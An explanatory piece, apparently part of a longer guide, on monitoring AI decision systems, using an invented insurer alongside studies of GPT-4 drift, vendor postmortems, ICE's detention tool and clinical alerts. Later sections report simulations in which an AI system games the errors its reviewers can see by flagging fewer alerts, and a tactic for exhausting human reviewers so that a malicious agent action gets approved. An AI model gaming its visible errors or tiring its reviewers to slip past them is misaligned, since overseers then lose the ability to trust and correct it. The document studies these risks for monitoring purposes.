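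Standardisation corrects only for features in the records. Suppose 200 of each version's hard claims came with documents in a foreign language, and nobody recorded this. A got 64% of those claims right and B got 44%, while both got 84% of the other hard claims right. The overall figures are still 80% for A and 82% for B, because claims with foreign-language documents made up a fifth of A's hard claims but only a twentieth of B's. B therefore appears to be better at hard claims, even though it is far worse at those with foreign-language documents and no better at the others.

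Standardising is reasonable if the mix changed because, say, a storm brought more hard claims. But B might instead give hard claims higher confidence scores, and so decide claims that A would have passed to a handler. A's 1,000 hard claims would then be the easiest ones, and comparing them with B's 4,000 would be biased against B. The analyst can check by calculating the share of hard claims among all claims that arrived, including escalated ones. If that share stayed the same, B changed the mix, and the fairest comparison is the total cost of reviews and errors across all claims.

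For the same reason, the analyst has to define "hard" claims by something the insurer knows when a claim arrives, such as a missing receipt. Each version calculates its own confidence scores, so an analyst who defined hard claims by low scores would be comparing a different group of claims for each version.

Weighting doesn't help with a kind of claim that only one version has handled. If the invented insurer started selling boat insurance in March, version A has no record of handling boat claims.

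### Giving both versions the same claims

A stronger design is to replay past claims through both versions, so that the mix of claims can't differ. The insurer needs the stored inputs as they stood at the time and a working copy of each version. Chandrasekaran lists replayability as one property of an auditable system, meaning that somebody can rerun an evaluation from the recorded commands, model outputs, labels and settings.

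If the records already hold A's proposals, the insurer only has to run B. But language models can give different answers to the same claim on different days, so the insurer should also run one version twice to see how often the two runs differ.

Replay saves a lot of reviewing. Suppose the two versions agree on 9,600 of A's 10,000 claims. Those claims can't affect which version is more accurate, so reviewers need to check only the other 400, for £4,000 instead of £100,000. If B was right on 255 of them and A on 145, B was right on 110 more claims, which makes it 1.1 percentage points more accurate. This shortcut works when the only choice is to pay or refuse, but if the versions also set amounts, both can be wrong in different ways.

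A replay can't reproduce the reactions of people or tools. If version B of a storm-damage agent asks the customer for a photo of the gutter, the stored file contains no reply, because version A never asked. A weather service may have revised its data since. The handlers' verdicts on escalated claims are also suspect, because they had seen A's proposals and may have accepted them too readily.

Shadow running comes closer to real use. Version A keeps making the decisions while B processes the same live claims, and B's proposals go only into the records. Both versions face the same storms and court rulings on the same day, so nobody can mistake the effects of those events for a difference between versions. The two records of each claim need a shared identifier and a mark that separates proposals from real decisions, or an analyst will count every claim twice. The insurer also has to block B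 from using any tool with lasting effects, because if B can write to the fraud register, it might report a real customer. Shadow running can't capture reactions to B, since no customer or handler sees its proposals.

Splitting live traffic at random between versions A and B can help tell a worse version from a harder month. The software assigns each new claim to A or B by chance, so the two groups have the same mix on average, even for features that nobody recorded. The records must hold the version assigned, the probability of that assignment and the version that actually decided the claim. If B crashes on the hardest claims and A takes them over, grouping claims by the version that decided them would make B look better than it is. Assigning customers rather than individual claims is also better, because a customer whose claim A refuses might otherwise resubmit it and get B.

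The drawback is that some customers get the worse version, and the insurer needs many outcomes to find out which version that is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.1 points, it would need about 5,000 known outcomes for each version. At 160 reviews a month, that would take more than five years. Running the other version in shadow on every claim makes this more practical, since reviewers can again focus on the claims where the two disagree.

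### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A public argument in 2023 also depended on whether the cases being compared were comparable. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent identical prompts to the March and June releases of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and reported large changes. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The general press covered the result in articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

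Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March release almost always guessed "prime" and the June release almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the original paper showed a loss of ability, since neither release had really been checking for factors.

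Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. By their figures, the June release labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it classified nearly all the composites correctly but hardly any of the primes.

Even this result depends on the mix of primes and composites. If the March release did as well on the primes as in the first test, it must have got about 70% of the composites right. Only about 11% of the numbers in the test's range, 1,000 to 20,000, are prime, so on numbers drawn at random from that range, the March release would have scored about 73% and the June release about 89%. The fall of 33 points would become a rise of 16, although a program that always answered "composite" would also score 89%. Accuracy on each kind of number is much more informative here than any overall figure.

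The two studies also used different kinds of composite numbers, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, so nobody can tell from the last digit that they are composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, and the March release correctly rejected numbers such as 16450 because they were even.

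Part of the change came from how GPT-4 responded to the prompt's instruction to think step by step. In March, it wrote an average of 638 characters per answer. In June, it didn't follow the instruction and averaged about four. Without the instruction, its accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a much smaller gap than with it. So if the invented insurer uses a new model with its old prompt and gets worse results, it should try a new prompt before deciding that the new model is worse.

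The two sides also disagreed about whether the March release could test for primes. Chen and colleagues read its reasoning for eight numbers and judged most of it sound, with the right conclusion for seven. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the release listed the possible factors without dividing by them. Eight examples are too few to settle this, but the insurer doesn't need to settle it because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a change in behaviour can break a product even if the underlying ability is intact. For example, the June release added explanatory text around its code, so software that ran the output directly would fail even if the code was correct.

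### What the laboratories' evaluations missed

The two releases of GPT-4 had different dates attached, but a system can also change while its name stays the same. In August 2025, users began to complain about worse answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run the model.

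From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other bugs began on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

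Anthropic's evaluations didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of bad requests would also have made it hard to detect. If the first bug had cut the share of good answers by 20 percentage points among the 0.8% of requests it affected, the overall share would have fallen by only 0.16 points. Records that identified the server would have let an analyst compare servers and see the full 20-point drop. The misrouting was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse month than others, and users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

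Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those not reported as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Records of the server, hardware and settings used for each answer could narrow such a search without revealing conversation text, though someone would still have to judge which answers were bad. Anthropic said it would continuously run quality evaluations on its production systems and build tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

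A second episode, in spring 2026, involved changes that Anthropic had made on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, to make responses faster.
- On 26 March, it shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made this happen at every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it was doing things.
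- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Weeks of internal tests had found nothing wrong with the instruction to be brief. Anthropic had released it on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so comparing the product before and after 16 April would have mixed the prompt's effect with the model's. To separate the two, engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations on both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models, which suggested that the prompt was the cause.

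This time, the account gives reasons other than privacy for the slow diagnosis. Two unrelated experiments had made the forgetting bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build. It also ran a small replay, asking two versions of its model to review the code changes that had introduced the bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. One bug isn't enough to rank two models, but an organisation can build a useful test set by saving every such failure.

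OpenAI's investigation of its coding tool found something closer to a harder month than a worse version. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports no single large fault behind users' complaints. In a growing share of sessions, the software had replaced the conversation with a summary to free up space, and performance fell with each summary. Users had also connected more external tools. The team also found smaller faults, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

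The team looked for a worse version by rerunning evaluations on every release of the tool from 0.40 onwards and on each type of hardware. It also made user feedback traceable to the machine that had produced the answer. The invented insurer could do the same by adding the server or region to its records, if its supplier provides that information.

### When a supplier changes the model without notice

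An insurer that rents a model has fewer ways to check it for changes than the company that runs it. Willison (2023), a software developer, complained about building on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways" every few months. Suppliers often offer dated snapshots, which help, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept each one for only a few months. After that, a customer can no longer run the old version in a shadow test or a random split, and may have only the old proposals in its own records.

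The invented insurer can watch for unannounced changes to its model much as Li did with a model judge, by sending it the same 200 old claims every day and checking whether its answers change more than they usually do from day to day. If those answers stay stable while the error rate on new claims rises, a change in the claims or the law is the more likely cause.

The insurer can measure the change without outcome data by using what Chen and colleagues call "mismatch", the share of prompts on which two versions give different final answers. In another of their tests, which involved counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June. But a high mismatch doesn't show which version is better, so reviewers still need to check some of the claims on which the answers changed.

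A daily test will often miss faults that affect few requests. With a bug like the one that affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, only one or two of the 200 claims would go to a bad server on an average day. If the routing is sticky, the insurer's test account might reach only good servers while its live claims go to bad ones. Spreading the test claims through the day and sending them along the same route as live claims makes that mismatch less likely.

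Once the insurer detects a change, it should treat claims from before and after the change as handled by two different versions, even if the supplier uses one name for both. Each record should include whatever model identifier the supplier returned, and an analyst can add the estimated date of the change later. The insurer should also recheck the threshold.

### Nineteen versions of a detention tool

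US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a scoring tool since 2012 to recommend whether to detain or release the people it arrests while their cases are pending. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes the tool's rules, which ICE released only after years of information requests and a lawsuit. Evans and Koulish found 19 versions and grouped them into three main sets of rules.

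Both the points and the cut-offs changed between versions. In 2013, two recent traffic offences gave a person four points for danger to the public, which counted as low risk. In January 2014, ICE lowered the top of the low range to three points, so the same person became medium risk. In February 2015, it stopped giving points for most traffic offences, and the person was low risk again. An analyst who compared "medium-risk" people across those years would be comparing different groups, the same problem as with the insurer's confidence scores. Comparing people by their past offences would be safer.

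ICE measured its tool's success by how often supervisors overrode the recommendations, and that rate changed along with the tool. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding 25% of the recommendations. ICE altered the scoring in 2014, partly to lower that figure, by moving the recommendations closer to what supervisors were already deciding. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE didn't base the change on evidence that people rated low-risk had gone on to commit crimes. A drop in overrides after such a change doesn't show that the predictions improved. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) calls the measure circular because the tool scored well whenever it agreed with the officers it was supposed to guide.

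Evans and Koulish worked out the rules mainly from rule files and memos, but case records were needed to show the rules' effects. In February 2015 the tool stopped recommending bond for anyone, and in June 2017 it stopped recommending release. A single person's file would have shown only a recommendation to detain them. Koulish and Evans analysed three sets of records, the first drawn from a file of 1.4 million cases, and found that ICE came to detain lower-risk people at almost the same rate as higher-risk people.

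In ICE's New York field office, the share of assessed people who were detained rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015 and 99% in 2018, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020). NYCLU attributes the rise to the tool's new recommendations. But between 2014 and 2015, the total number of decisions fell from 3,920 to 1,926, and the number of people detained fell too. The government had announced new enforcement priorities in late 2014, so ICE may have been arresting different kinds of people. The yearly figures alone can't separate the effect of the tool's new rules from the effect of a different mix of cases.

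Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, got closer to the effect of a single update by using its exact date. ICE removed the option to recommend release on 5 June 2017, and Hausman looked for a sudden change at that date, a method called regression discontinuity in time. This method assumes that nothing else affecting detention, including the mix of people arrested, changed abruptly that day. He found that the share of people released, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%.

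The method measures the combined effect of all the changes in the update. ICE also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and Hausman couldn't measure how much the changes to the flight-risk scores mattered compared with the changes to the recommendations. The records lacked demographic information, so he couldn't examine whether the effect differed by race or nationality.

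Replaying old cases through the new rules would have predicted many more recommendations to detain, but not how officers would respond. Before the update, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Afterwards, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

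## When escalations pile up in a few kinds of case

Escalations are concentrated when a few segments account for a much larger share of escalations than of cases. Suppose that 500 of the invented insurer's 10,000 claims in October come with a foreign-language invoice. The system escalates 400 of them (80%), but only 1,600 of the other 9,500 claims (16.8%). Claims with foreign-language invoices are therefore 5% of all claims but 20% of escalations.

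The overall escalation rate gives little reason to look for a pile-up in one kind of case. In September, the system escalated 17% of claims with foreign-language invoices, about the same as for other claims, and the overall rate was 16.9%. In October, the overall rate was 20%, which is normal for the invented insurer. A manager who watched only the total would see a quiet month followed by a normal one, although all 315 extra escalations came from the small segment of claims with foreign-language invoices.

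### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure compares a segment's escalation rate with the rate for all other claims:

relative rate = (segment's escalations ÷ segment's claims) ÷ (other escalations ÷ other claims)

For the foreign-language invoices, this ratio was 1.0 in September and 4.75 in October. Dividing by the overall rate instead would give 4.0 for October, because the segment's escalations raise the overall rate.

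An analyst with hundreds of segments may want a single number for all of them. One option is the share of escalations that come from the few segments with the most:

top-three share = escalations in the three largest contributors ÷ all escalations

Another is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It adds up the squares of the shares:

Herfindahl index = Σ (segment's escalations ÷ all escalations)²

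The index is 1 if every escalation comes from one segment. If 20 segments contribute equally, it is 1/20, or 0.05.

Here are the invented insurer's figures, with foreign-language invoices counted separately from the other claim types:

| Segment (invented data) | Claims each month | Escalations, September | Escalations, October | Rate, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-language invoices | 500 | 85 | 400 | 80% |
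| Vet bills | 3,000 | 480 | 480 | 16% |
| Theft | 2,000 | 360 | 360 | 18% |
| Water damage | 2,000 | 340 | 340 | 17% |
| Travel | 1,500 | 270 | 270 | 18% |
| Other | 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,685 | 2,000 | 20% |

Both summary measures move the wrong way. The top-three share falls from 70% to 62% and the Herfindahl index from 0.204 to 0.183, because escalations have, in a sense, become more evenly spread. Vet bills produce many escalations because there are many vet bills, so a jump in a small segment brings its share closer to theirs.

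The analyst can fix this in two ways. One is to compare the top segments' share of escalations with their share of claims. In September the top three had 70% of both, while in October they had 62% of the escalations but only 55% of the claims. The other is to divide the claims into groups of equal size. With 20 groups of 500 claims, the Herfindahl index would rise from about 0.05 to 0.074. The relative rate needs neither fix, so it is the best of the three measures for finding a problem, though it can be high by chance in a very small segment.

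Analysts can't use any measure to find a segment that isn't identifiable in the records. Suppose the invented insurer records the type of claim but not the language of the invoice, and 300 of the 500 foreign-language invoices belong to travel claims. The escalation rate for all travel claims would rise from 18% to 28%. An analyst might notice the rise, but would probably look first for a change in travel claims.

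### Eleven alerts out of 1,500

Hospitals have a similar problem with interruptive alerts, which are pop-up warnings that stop a clinician's work until someone responds. Dismissing an alert is called an "override". *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 such alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, over six months of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

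Clinicians dismissed those eleven about 95% of the time and the others about 75% of the time. Most of the concentration therefore came from how often the eleven appeared, just as vet bills top the invented insurer's table because there are so many of them.

Eight of the eleven alerts were stable, and the other three rose sharply during the study. One of the three warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it.

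Interviews explained the rise in overrides. The Mayo Clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The alert had started as a tool for infection-control administrators, but a later redesign also showed it to bedside nurses, who felt that this kind of surveillance wasn't their job. Many nurses at that site were also new. The records showed when and where overrides rose, but they couldn't show what the nurses thought of the alert.

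### Six explanations for the invoices

The invented insurer's records can narrow down the causes before anyone starts interviewing. At least six explanations would fit an 80% escalation rate:

| Explanation | Field to check | What the entries would show |
|---|---|---|
| The claims are hard | Reviewer's verdict | Handlers overturn many proposals |
| The system is too cautious | Reviewer's verdict | Handlers uphold nearly every proposal |
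| An input is missing | Inputs | The translated text is blank or cut short |
| One rule is firing | Reason for escalation | Most records name the same rule, whatever the score |
| The version changed | Version and time | The rate jumps on the day of the switch |
| People are sending such claims on purpose | Inputs, case identifier and time | Near-identical invoices arrive in bursts |

Foreign-language invoices were presumably just as hard in September, which counts against difficulty alone as the explanation. Daily figures would help more, because a monthly rate of 80% could mean 17% for the first week and 100% afterwards, which would suggest that something broke on a particular day. The analyst should also check the recorded threshold, in case someone raised it for this segment.

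Several explanations can be true at once. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a clinician describes patients whose files list opioids as an allergy because the drugs once made them itch. Every new opioid order then sets off an allergy alert, and the clinician has to state again that the allergy isn't real. The allergy rule would be the correct reason to give for each alert, but the fault is in an old entry that the rule reads. Switching off the rule would put patients with real allergies at risk.

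Reasons are most useful when software writes them from a fixed list. *Trace2Policy* (2026) tested a system that checks waybills, the documents that accompany shipped goods. In one run, the software sent 13.5% of the waybills to a language model, and every call failed with a server error. The benchmark kept no log of calls to the model, but the researchers could work out what had happened because the software recorded a distinctive reason, "default-pass", for each failure. They could have mistaken these failures for approvals by the model if they had seen only the final decisions.

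The reasons people enter for overriding alerts are often useless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override" from a menu, which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. Of the 13,461 reasons staff typed themselves, 68% were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

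Deliberate submission is the hardest explanation to confirm. A fraud ring might have noticed that handlers struggle to check foreign invoices. Sixty similar invoices from one Greek clinic in one week could come from such a ring, or from a coach crash involving sixty of the invented insurer's customers. An investigator can use the records to find out which clinic to call.

### Too cautious or too weak

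Reviewers' verdicts are the main evidence for deciding whether the system is too cautious with foreign-language invoices or bad at judging them. Suppose the insurer's handlers uphold 392 of the 400 escalated proposals. The system was right on 98% of claims it had scored below 0.90, so its scores for these claims are too low. Without review, the system's errors would have cost £800, while the reviews cost £4,000. The insurer should recalibrate the scores for these claims or give them a lower threshold. If a language model chooses when to escalate, its implicit threshold may be too strict for these claims.

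If the handlers overturn 160 of the 400 proposals, the system is right only 60% of the time. Had it acted alone, its errors would have cost £16,000, compared with £4,000 for the reviews, so escalation is the correct response and a lower threshold would make things worse. The insurer needs a better model or a better translation tool. With £10 reviews and £100 errors, escalation saves money when handlers overturn more than 40 of the 400 proposals. An analyst should still look within the segment, because nearly all 160 overturned proposals might involve handwritten invoices, and the system might handle printed ones well.

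All of this assumes the handlers are right. If they can't read Greek either, they may accept whatever the system proposes. Suppose 160 of the proposals are wrong but the handlers notice only one error in 20. They will overturn eight and uphold 392, as they would if the system had made only eight errors and the handlers had caught them all.

Good evidence shows that a recommendation influences the person who reviews it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which US bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's risk predictions did not. Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a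 decision for the judge. A claims handler's decisions could also have unequal consequences if overturning a proposal means writing a justification and upholding it takes one click.

The invented insurer could test its handlers by giving 50 of the 392 upheld claims to a second reviewer who reads the language and can't see the proposal or the first verdict. The reviewer should find no wrong decisions if the handlers caught every error, and about 19 if they missed 95% of errors. At the usual price this check would cost £500, though a Greek-speaking handler may charge more.

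### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how experienced staff respond to wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that showed workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. If a child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from home, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

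Some of the tool's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it calculated scores from incomplete histories. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct data and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close. The comparison was possible only because the county had saved the displayed scores, since nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards.

The workers caught many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations largely supported these choices. Of the families investigated in that score range, social workers accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low, but only 15% of the others.

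Scores that were too high were harder to spot. Workers went against the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all cases that had it and 43% of those that had it by mistake. Someone monitoring the hotline might have noticed that difference, but it would have been only a weak sign of bad inputs.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The workers could still look at the administrative data themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was retrospective and didn't vary these conditions, so it couldn't test either explanation, but both are worth checking at the invented insurer. A handler can notice that the system misread an invoice by opening the original, but probably not from the system's English summary alone. A handler hired after the system arrived may never have assessed a foreign invoice without it.

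### Judges who override an algorithm

People also override recommendations that are right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analysed 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

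If we counted every override as an error by the algorithm, we would conclude that it was far too harsh on high-risk defendants. To check this, Angelova and colleagues needed to know how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again under the algorithm's choices. They had no such outcomes for detained defendants, which is the same selective labels problem that Lakkaraju and colleagues faced.

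Their solution uses the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random. It has three steps:

- For defendants at or below a given risk score, they compared judges who released different shares of them, and extrapolated to the misconduct rate expected if a judge released them all.
- They repeated this at many risk scores, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each possible release rate.
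- They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look bad merely for releasing more people.

On average, defendants' misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm's, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The results assume that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires, but the findings were similar for several definitions of misconduct and for different groups of defendants.

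The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their advantage seems to have come from making better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Counting overrides would not have identified the skilled judges. Even the full method usually couldn't identify them individually, although the average judge had about 600 cases.

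Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Given these results, some of the 160 overturned proposals may have been right. If half of them were, the invented insurer's handlers would have corrected 80 errors and introduced 80 new ones, so the £4,000 spent on reviews would have left the number of errors unchanged.

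However, handlers may well do better than judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where the truth already exists and a person could in principle find it, from predictions of how people will behave. Whether a garage replaced a bumper is a diagnostic question. The insurer can check its handlers by comparing their verdicts with later outcomes, or with blind second reviews of both upheld and overturned claims.

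### Reviewers who tire

Needless escalations can also make reviewers worse at handling the necessary ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that an AI coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or releasing software. A separate language model scored most of them for risk, fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a simulated person reviewed every action above a chosen score. Turan assumed that the reviewer is perfect at first and becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews, called the capacity:

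reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards. If the system escalates too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it escalates too much, the tired reviewer approves them. Turan looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest through:

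| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The percentages also depend on details of the setup. Most of the 125 actions were chosen to be difficult, one person decided which were dangerous, and the formula gives the reviewer no chance to rest. Real reviewers could tire much more slowly, and they make mistakes even when fresh. The simulation does show that escalating more isn't automatically the safe choice when reviewers' reliability depends on their workload.

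An attacker could exploit this. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action behind harmless ones to exhaust a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. At the invented insurer, someone could send hundreds of dull foreign-language invoices to distract handlers from a forged bill.

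Fatigue could also raise the cost of the October invoices, even without an attack. Suppose the 315 extra reviews tire the invented insurer's handlers enough to raise their error rate on the other 1,600 escalated claims from 3% to 5%. That would mean 32 more errors, costing £3,200, slightly more than the £3,150 cost of the extra reviews. An analyst who looked only at the invoices would miss the cost of these errors, which is about half the total.

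Turan limits the argument to subjective judgements with delayed outcomes, such as borderline decisions in content moderation. When the correct answer later becomes known, Turan recommends measuring both the person and the system against it. The hypothetical insurer can do this for some claims. Its records include timestamps and later outcomes, so it can plot handlers' error rates against the number of claims they had already reviewed that day.

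### When escalations fall

Escalations can fall because the system has improved or because it has started to decide cases without the evidence it needs. Suppose the invented insurer's escalation rate for foreign-language invoices drops from 80% in October to 10% in November. The supplier may have fixed the translation tool, or an update may have made the software treat an unreadable invoice as an empty field and score the claim on everything else.

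Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, measures this failure with CACE-Bench, a benchmark of simulated credit cases. Each case requires evidence from several outside sources, which don't always respond. If a source needed for the compliance check gives no answer, the case is undecidable and the correct response is to escalate it. Akhtyamov defines the silent-decision rate as follows:

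silent-decision rate = undecidable cases that the system decided anyway ÷ all undecidable cases

In the main run, 3,582 of the 23,000 cases (15.6%) were undecidable. A system that ignored whether its sources had responded decided 55.1% of these anyway, so it escalated only about 7% of all cases for lack of evidence, less than half as many as it should have. A manager who judged systems by how rarely they escalated would have preferred it to a system that worked properly.

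Adding a layer that checks and corrects the first decision cut the silent-decision rate to 6.5%. But Akhtyamov set the simulated layer to detect 85% of errors and correct 92% of those it detected, so the improvement doesn't show how well a real checking layer would perform. The cases were also synthetic, so 55.1% is not an estimate for real lenders.

An organisation can calculate the rate from real records only if they show which evidence was missing. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes software that permits or blocks the actions of AI agents. In some settings, the software can still decide when it can't read certain data, such as how many calls an agent has made. It then logs the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of "passed".

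The invented insurer could use entries like that to explain its November figures. Suppose 350 of the 500 foreign-language invoices were unreadable, and the system escalated 50 of them but decided the other 300 by itself. Its silent-decision rate would be 300 ÷ 350, or 86%, and the fall in escalations would reflect a fault rather than an improvement.

Trying to reduce needless escalations can cause the same failure. In another of Akhtyamov's simulations, a system that screens financial alerts adjusted itself after a change in the rules. Analysts reviewed every alert it flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw nearly all its false alarms and few of its misses. When the system could adopt any change that reduced the errors analysts saw, it often reduced them by flagging fewer alerts. In 49 of 90 runs, it missed more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs,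 false alarms fell to 2% while the average share of missed cases reached 80%.

The invented insurer would run a similar risk if it tuned its system only on handlers' complaints about pointless reviews. Testing each change on a random sample of all claims, including those decided automatically, would reveal any new errors.

Hospitals have found that missing warnings are hard to notice. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded clinicians to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug. The alert stopped working when another system changed the drug's internal identifier. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*, the researchers found the first of four such faults by chance during a demonstration, and the other three by reviewing records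 of when alerts had fired. A monitoring team should therefore investigate sudden falls in any segment's escalation rate as well as sudden rises.

### Overrides and "AI epidemiology"

The hypothetical insurer has only its own claims to learn from, although other insurers may have the same trouble with foreign invoices. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a standard way to record how experts respond to AI, so that institutions can find patterns of error without understanding how a model works internally. The name is an analogy with public health, where epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone knew the molecular mechanism.

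The proposed record has eight fields. A language model acting as a judge fills in the task, the AI's conclusion, its stated reasons and the severity of a possible mistake. It also scores how well the conclusion fits the institution's policy and how well the evidence supports the reasons. The last two fields record whether the expert overrode the AI and, if so, what the expert chose instead.

An institution would then compare override rates by type of task and by field of work, and investigate any type of task on which experts often override the AI. Tempest-Walters considers the experts' replacement decisions even more useful, because they show the direction of the disagreement. At the invented insurer, an analyst might find that handlers keep changing "refuse" to "pay" on Greek medical bills but "pay" to "refuse" on Spanish repair bills, a difference that a single override rate would not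 show.

Tempest-Walters mainly describes institutions reading their own records. Comparing override patterns across institutions would require them all to measure the same thing. The paper cites cholesterol testing, where laboratories' results were too inconsistent to compare until a US programme standardised them. Two insurers would have a similar problem if one counted every edited payment as an override and the other counted only reversed decisions. The kind of monitoring the invented insurer does would also require a confidence score and a threshold, which the eight fields don't include.

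So far, Tempest-Walters has tested only a small part of the proposal. A language model acting as judge scored treatment plans that two older GPT models and a board of specialists had written for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. When it scored the same plans again, it gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81%. The judge is fairly consistent, but repeating the scoring doesn't show whether the scores are right. It rated the specialists' plans slightly below GPT-4's on evidence, partly because the specialists gave brief reasons and drew on research outside the guideline that the judge used. No expert overrode a decision in the test, so Tempest-Walters had to reconstruct the overrides from the specialists' published plans.

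The plan for further work has three stages. The first is a pilot in one or more institutions to check that the scores are reliable in practice. The second would test whether institutions can learn anything useful from the scores and override patterns, and the third would test whether low scores correlate with bad outcomes.

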